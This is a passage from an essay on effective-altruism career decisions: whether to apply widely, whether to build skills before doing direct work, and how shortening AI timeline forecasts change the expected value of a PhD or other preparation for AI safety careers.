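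Lawsen would ask about replaceability only when you hold two offers that seem equally good for you and for the world. You can ask each employer how close the next candidate was. If one has three others nearly as good, and the other has searched for nine months and found nobody else who met its standard, the second job is the better choice. This only works if both employers are equally frank, and an employer who wants you has a reason to exaggerate how hard you would be to replace.

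### People who rule themselves out

Experiments suggest that some good candidates don't apply. In *Whether to Apply*, Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (2024) found that in fields people associate with men, qualified women were significantly less likely than similarly qualified men to apply for harder, better-paid work. In one experiment, they posed as an employer on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and offered an intermediate job and an expert one. Women's Agenda's *Vague language in job ads push women away, new research shows* reports that 6% of women applied for the expert job, compared with 22% of qualified men. When the advert stated the exact test score required, 29% of women applied. Clearer requirements had mixed effects on men.

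An earlier version of the paper, *When to Apply?* (2021), traces the gap to women's lower ratings of their own ability and their different ideas of how qualified an applicant needed to be. An employer can correct those ideas by publishing the standard it uses, and applicants can ask what it is.

None of this tests whether people stay away because they think they're replaceable, though a larger experiment comes a little closer. *The More you Know* describes how researchers showed some of two million job seekers how many people had already started an application for a post. This made them 2–5% more likely to apply, and drew in more women. Seeing the competition didn't put people off on average, but most of them presumably weren't worrying about their counterfactual impact.

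### What it costs to apply widely

In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, an applicant writing as yeedrag (2025) reports spending about 60 hours on applications to seven programmes. The quickest took 3 hours and the longest, for MATS, took 22. MATS made no offer, but three other programmes did. One of them, SPAR, first sent a rejection and reversed it only after two mentors got in touch to ask what had happened. At the same average time per application, 20 applications would take more than four working weeks, though someone who was rejected at the first stage more often would spend less.

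Pivotal proposes estimating the value of an application by subtracting the value of what you'd otherwise do from the value of the place, then multiplying the result by your chance of getting in. You then add a little for what you'd learn from applying and subtract the cost of your time. In its example, an imaginary undergraduate has a 2% chance of a fellowship worth £7,500 in money and £8,000 in other benefits, and would otherwise earn £3,000. The expected gain is £250. Adding £10 for information and subtracting £80 for four hours' work leaves £180, so applying is worthwhile.

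The early-career professional in the example has a 10% chance of success but would give up £16,000. The expected gain is slightly negative if applying takes three hours, valued at £60 an hour, and slightly positive if it takes two. These answers depend heavily on guesses. For example, the undergraduate's gain falls to £20 without the £8,000 of other benefits.

Pivotal wants applicants, and one discouraged reader objected that its calculation was too optimistic. Job hunters would often spend those hours on another application, so applying should be compared with trying for a job they have a better chance of getting. A few exceptional candidates may have most of the chances, leaving everyone else with almost none. Most rejections come without feedback, and a string of them is demoralising. Pivotal replied that someone who hates applying can value their time more highly, perhaps at £200 an hour.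 At that rate, the undergraduate shouldn't apply.

Someone who leaves a job to look for another gives up far more. MacKinlay imagines a software engineer in her thirties who gives a tenth of her income to charity and has saved enough for six months of searching. If she pauses her donations and fails, the causes she supports have lost money for nothing. He shows that if ability is thin-tailed, then past a certain number of people, each extra person who tries this does more harm than good. If ability is heavy-tailed, it can be worthwhile for many more people to try, because one of them may be extraordinary. Wiblin's model has the same unknown, and MacKinlay complains that the people taking the risk can't tell which case applies.

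It makes sense for most people to apply while still employed or studying, and to decide at each stage whether to continue. The first form often takes an hour or two, and by the time an employer asks for a day's work, your chances are much better. Jess Smith, an operations specialist at 80,000 Hours, regrets that she didn't keep all her answers in one place, and that she put effort into applying before checking what an employer was like to work for.

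## Should someone build skills first if powerful AI may be close?

### The million and the first thousand

People who know what kind of work suits them often have to choose between doing some good now and learning to do more good later. Lawsen thinks too many of them choose the immediate good. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he imagines winning £1 million and, having set things up badly, giving it away at £1,000 a year for 1,000 years. He should care about the good that the whole million does, so he might first hire researchers to help decide where the rest should go, even though this leaves less to give.

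The same reasoning works for a career, provided it's a long one. Suppose a graduate expects to work for 40 years, each counting equally, and does no direct good in the first two. They still do more good overall if those two years make them more than about 5% more useful in the other 38. Most decent first jobs would probably improve their skills by enough to do that.

Rodriguez made this mistake partly because of her friends. She wanted to live by her values and wanted others in effective altruism to see that she did, so she leaned towards employers that obviously did good. Lawsen would have told her that her values were about doing the most good, whenever that good happened. He also thinks a conventional, prestigious internship may have been the braver choice, since she would have had to explain it to the people whose opinions she cared about.

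Lawsen wants anyone who takes a conventional job to have a plausible story about how it will eventually help, including something they can measure. He suggests completing the sentence "I'll know I'm doing this well because..."

### Good teachers and well-run employers

Lawsen would prioritise learning in the first couple of jobs. A student who may need to write good code could take an internship at Google, where most people are good at it. He also wants people to try several kinds of work before specialising. Someone who knows they're good at one thing can easily spend every internship and their first three jobs on it. If they try three things and the original one turns out best, he still thinks the other two trials were useful, because either could have been better.

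Mentorship is Lawsen's main example of conventional career wisdom that altruists ignore. He says he learned more from Michelle, his manager at 80,000 Hours, than from anyone else in his working life. He could tell her that he'd messed something up and ask what he should have done instead. An ideal mentor would also share your values, know you well, have plenty of time, and supervise work that matters. Very few people fit that description, especially in a small, young field that people entered because others had neglected it.

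Lawsen would accept a somewhat less relevant research topic to get a better teacher. He imagines a graduate student who cares about clean air as a protection against pandemics and is choosing between two supervisors. One produces phenomenal students year after year, while the other works on clean air but hasn't yet shown how well they supervise. Lawsen would talk to both supervisors' current students first, but he thinks the proven supervisor is the better choice more often than people recognise, as long as the research isn't actively harmful.

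Lawsen makes a similar case for employers with a long record of turning bright graduates into valuable staff, though a three-person startup may give new staff responsibility sooner. Many of the people whose quantitative thinking most impresses him have worked at the trading firm Jane Street. As he partly admits, this is weak evidence that the firm trains people well, because it also recruits very talented people. A fairer test would compare its staff with applicants it almost hired.

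### A job you'd enjoy can still be a good one

Altruists often distrust jobs like these because they offer money, status and interesting puzzles. They worry about "suspicious convergence": if your selfish wishes and your moral reasoning favour the same job, you may be making up the moral reasoning. Lawsen thinks this worry is reasonable but that people take it too far. They rule out a job because they notice a selfish reason to take it, and ignore the unselfish reasons.

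Finding out that you'd love a job is a reason to trust your argument for it a bit less, and perhaps to ask somebody else to check it, but it isn't evidence that the job does less good. If anything, you might do more good in it, since people tend to work harder and stay longer at jobs they like. Lawsen adds that the considerations in a decision don't have to balance, and sometimes most of them favour the pleasant option.

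To find options you've ruled out too quickly, he suggests imagining what you would choose if a luck potion made any choice turn out to be great for the world. Your final decision will probably differ, but that path is worth looking at before you reject it. People prone to guilt could ask a friend or adviser which rejected options deserve another look.

### Ngo's earlier case for leaving the bubble

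Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, had made much of this argument four years earlier in *The career and the community* (2019). He thought most effective altruists should spend at least their first few years building career capital, usually outside the movement's own organisations. He argued that most of the best mentors and most of the experienced people worth knowing were elsewhere. Working elsewhere would also let people spot opportunities the movement had missed, and a few might reach positions such as senior executive at the World Bank, where they could influence governments.

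Ngo guessed that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer, because someone has to supervise them. He thought the same person might be more than ten times as valuable after some years of outside experience. He called the first guess "very uninformed" and was very uncertain about the second.

He says more than Lawsen about why people make the mistake. The people who give out money and advice mostly work at the movement's organisations, so young people come to see those jobs as high status. Each organisation also wants as many applicants as possible, and together they give the impression that everyone ought to apply.

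Ngo also takes the risks of waiting more seriously. People's values may drift when they spend years among colleagues who don't share them, and many keep collecting career capital without ever using it. Because of these risks, training has to help more to justify the delay. If there's a 30% chance that the graduate with 40 years ahead never comes back to the problem, the two years of training have to make them about 50% more useful, instead of 5%.

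### Running a group you dislike

Lawsen has often met students who are excellent at computer science or maths, have perhaps published a paper or two, and also run an effective altruism group, which they find a nightmare to organise. Their research feels unimportant to them because it was on a topic like robotics, whereas the group seems to be doing good now. He would tell them to hand the group to someone who wants it, or to stop running it, because teaching an introductory course to five people probably matters much less than slightly improving their chance of an important breakthrough later.

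The counterargument is that an organiser who persuades one equally talented student to go into AI safety may have done as much good as they would have by going into it themselves. Lawsen agrees that some student groups have had a massive impact, but suspects this came mostly from organisers who were keen on the work, not from people who did it out of obligation.

Other people turn to community work because they think they can't contribute to AI directly. Lawsen would ask them what skills they are building and whether they expect to use them. If they enjoy the work and have time to spare, it doesn't need to lead to anything else.

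### When the career may be short

Building skills first is harder to justify if the useful part of a career may last only a few years. To make up for the time it takes, two years of training has to make someone only 5% more useful if they have 40 years left, but 25% more useful if they have ten, and 67% if they have five. Lawsen accepts that you shouldn't spend a decade preparing if you knew that AI would arrive in a few years and make all later work useless. But if you only think it will come in the next few decades, you have about a normal career ahead of you.

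Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, though, and the most likely year may not be the one in which you could help most. Someone who needs five years to become useful won't do much good if it arrives in three, so they should mostly plan for futures in which it takes longer. Rodriguez had felt guilty about not working on AI governance, and was relieved when someone pointed out that if AI came very soon, the useful people would be those already in mid-career who had thought about it for years.

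People who rush to start often take whatever work is available. Lawsen's examples include new graduates who turn down a top engineering internship to do independent AI safety research, where they get little feedback and have less to show later employers. He has been enthusiastic about independent research for some people, mostly senior researchers moving from another field.

Lawsen makes a large exception for people who can already get the job they want in the long run. If someone wants to be a research engineer and a good alignment team (one that works on making AI systems do what people intend) offers them a job, they should take it. Doing the job is also one of the best ways to learn it.

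### The PhD calculation

Lawsen put numbers on this in a March 2023 post, *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*. He used forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The forecasters gave a 9% chance that AGI, as the question defined it, had already arrived, and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, about six years after the post.

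On these figures, a six-year delay leaves a career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes you more than about 2.2 times as useful.

The calculation depends on some strong assumptions. Lawsen assumed that work after AGI would be worth nothing, though he thought this was very unlikely. He also assumed that work would be equally valuable in every year before AGI, and that the years of delay would produce nothing.

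A less obvious simplification is that he treated a career as all or nothing. Someone who starts now gets full credit even if AGI arrives next year, when they've worked for only one year. If we instead count expected years of work, assuming a 40-year career and interpolating linearly between his forecast figures, someone who starts now gets about 11 years and someone who starts in six years gets about 7. The delay then keeps a little over 60% of the value, so a person would need to become only about 1.6 times as useful to make up for it.

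Lawsen told readers not to take the forecasts at face value, because nobody can reliably predict when powerful AI will arrive. He thought the extra uncertainty should spread the probabilities over a wider range of dates, which makes planning around a single date even less sensible. He acknowledged that it also puts more weight on very early dates. His main conclusion was that a person's fit with a particular PhD matters more than their timelines.

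### Todd's objection

Benjamin Todd replied in the comments that Lawsen had understated the urgency. He thought the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and would probably still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrived. Helping to build a growing field is worth more early than late, so he valued each year's head start at roughly 10–20%.

Todd didn't put this into Lawsen's calculation, but doing so would raise the threshold from 2.2 to between 3.9 and 6.6, because over six years 10% a year compounds to a factor of 1.77 and 20% to 2.99. Few people could expect a PhD to make them that much more useful.

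He also argued that some research has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year won't achieve nearly as much as ten people working for ten. And he argued that if the community has more influence when AGI comes soon, its members should act as though timelines are shorter than they believe. For example, a community that gives equal odds to short, medium and long timelines might put 70% of its effort into the short ones.

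Lawsen replied that Todd had also left out considerations that favour waiting. People working just before AGI will know much better what it looks like. In the episode, Lawsen says he expects most of the useful alignment work to happen very close to AGI, though he calls this controversial. Experienced researchers may also become more valuable as the field grows, because newcomers need someone to direct them. Todd agreed that he should have mentioned reasons why later work might be worth more.

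Lawsen also pointed out that a PhD mostly replaces the most junior years of a career, rather than delaying every year of it by six years. Ten years from now, someone who did a PhD and someone who skipped it would both be working in the same crowded field, so growth lowers the value of their work equally. The range of 3.9 to 6.6 is therefore too high for a typical PhD. It fits community building better, because a person who puts that off does the same work later, in a bigger field. PhD students also do research, and Lawsen mentions an important paper that Collin Burns published in his second year.

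Another commenter thought Lawsen's title claimed too much. They argued that if AGI looks closer than it used to, fewer people should do PhDs, and those who do should be a better fit for them. That seems right, and it's compatible with most of what Lawsen wrote.

### The same calculation in late 2026

Forecasts now put powerful AI much closer. In the May 2026 interview that Qureshi summarises, Todd cites Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who gives a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. On that estimate, someone who spends two years building skills from December 2026 has a 40% chance of finishing before AI research is automated, so the delay would have to make them 2.5 times as useful to make up for the risk.

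In November the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

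The table applies Lawsen's method to each forecast, and the last column adds Todd's 10–20% a year.

| Forecast | Delay | Value kept | Usefulness needed | With Todd's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, early 2023 | 6 years | 45% | 2.2 times | 3.9–6.6 times |
| Jack Clark, 2026 | 2 years | 40% | 2.5 times | 3.0–3.6 times |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 1 year | 35–65% | 1.5–2.9 times | 1.7–3.4 times |

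One or two years of preparation now have to achieve about as much as six did in 2023. But the rows concern different events, and automating AI research wouldn't necessarily end useful human work. Lifland and colleagues say a superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers with no AI. People working alongside the AI could still contribute, as could people in government, communications or security. If work after automation kept a quarter of its value, the two-year delay in Clark's row would preserve 55% of the total value instead of 40%, and the threshold would fall to 1.8. Lawsen's assumption that later work is worthless would be much closer to the truth if AI beat top experts at virtually all tasks.

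The forecasts have also moved a lot in a year. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By spring, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, reported only slightly shorter timelines. The sharp change came less than three months later. Someone who rewrote their career plan after each update would have got very little done. Still, every change in 2026 was towards earlier dates, which makes it hard to defend a plan that would bring benefits only in the 2040s.

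### Preparing in months

80,000 Hours has also moved this way, shifting its focus in 2025 towards helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. By May 2026, Todd was describing a move into AI risk as taking months. According to Qureshi, Todd suggests starting with 11 essential readings and an introductory course, then choosing a path, talking to people at the organisations you'd like to join, applying widely, and building a project to show employers. People at those organisations can tell you what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate. Todd also recommends *How to get into AI safety in 3 months*, a guide by Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours.

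Employers mostly lack experienced people, though, and three months won't turn a beginner into one. Todd hasn't ruled out longer preparation. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026), he plans across three scenarios. In the first, companies automate AI research within about one to four years, and AI then makes several years' progress in a year or less. In the second, automation comes in the early 2030s and the acceleration depends on building more chips, so very powerful AI doesn't arrive until the end of that decade. In the third, which he thinks is increasingly unlikely, progress stalls until somebody finds a new approach or can afford far more computing power.

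Lawsen tells people to plan around the years in which they could do the most good, which needn't end when AGI arrives. For AI work, he expects these to be the years just before and after it, and possibly 10 or 15 years after if change is slow. He thinks everyone should plan for at least five or ten years. Short timelines should affect a senior official's plans more than a new graduate's, because the official can do a lot in 2027.

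Todd says that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in roughly four or five years. It takes exactly five years of work after the year of training, or six in all. On a five-year horizon, a 20% gain therefore falls just short, because four years at 1.2 times your old output equal 4.8 years of work at your old rate. A 25% gain breaks even. Todd thinks many people can do better than that, for instance by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

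### Is a PhD still worth starting?

A six-year PhD that began in autumn 2027 would end in 2033. If you think there's a 20% chance your work will still matter by then, the PhD must make you five times as useful, by Lawsen's calculation. Hardly anyone could count on that, so the case for a PhD now depends mainly on what a student can do during it and whether they would leave if something better came up.

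Lawsen had not revised his post as of August 2026. His move to a team that works on short timelines doesn't contradict it, because he was already experienced enough to be useful soon. The 80,000 Hours career review *AI safety technical research* still says that a place in a top-ten machine learning PhD program puts someone on track to become a research lead.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a PhD in AI safety in Germany, argues against doing one. Academics have less computing power and less access to the most advanced models, so they can easily spend years on a problem that matters little to the companies building those models. Feedback is slow, and a student may see a busy supervisor once a week. Machine learning employers care more about good work than degrees, and neither Google's nor Anthropic's head of interpretability has a graduate degree. But a PhD gives some students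 the freedom to develop their own research judgement, and a place is often easier to get than a job in AI safety. According to one commenter, a PhD is the easiest way for someone without one to get research funding, and students can still do fellowships along the way.

The former student had planned from the start to reconsider partway through and be ready to leave. That plan works much like a review date, and it makes a PhD a smaller commitment than six years. Lawsen noted that it's easier to drop out of a PhD than to get into one. But leaving helps only if you change your mind before AGI arrives, so in 2026 the first review should probably come within the first year.
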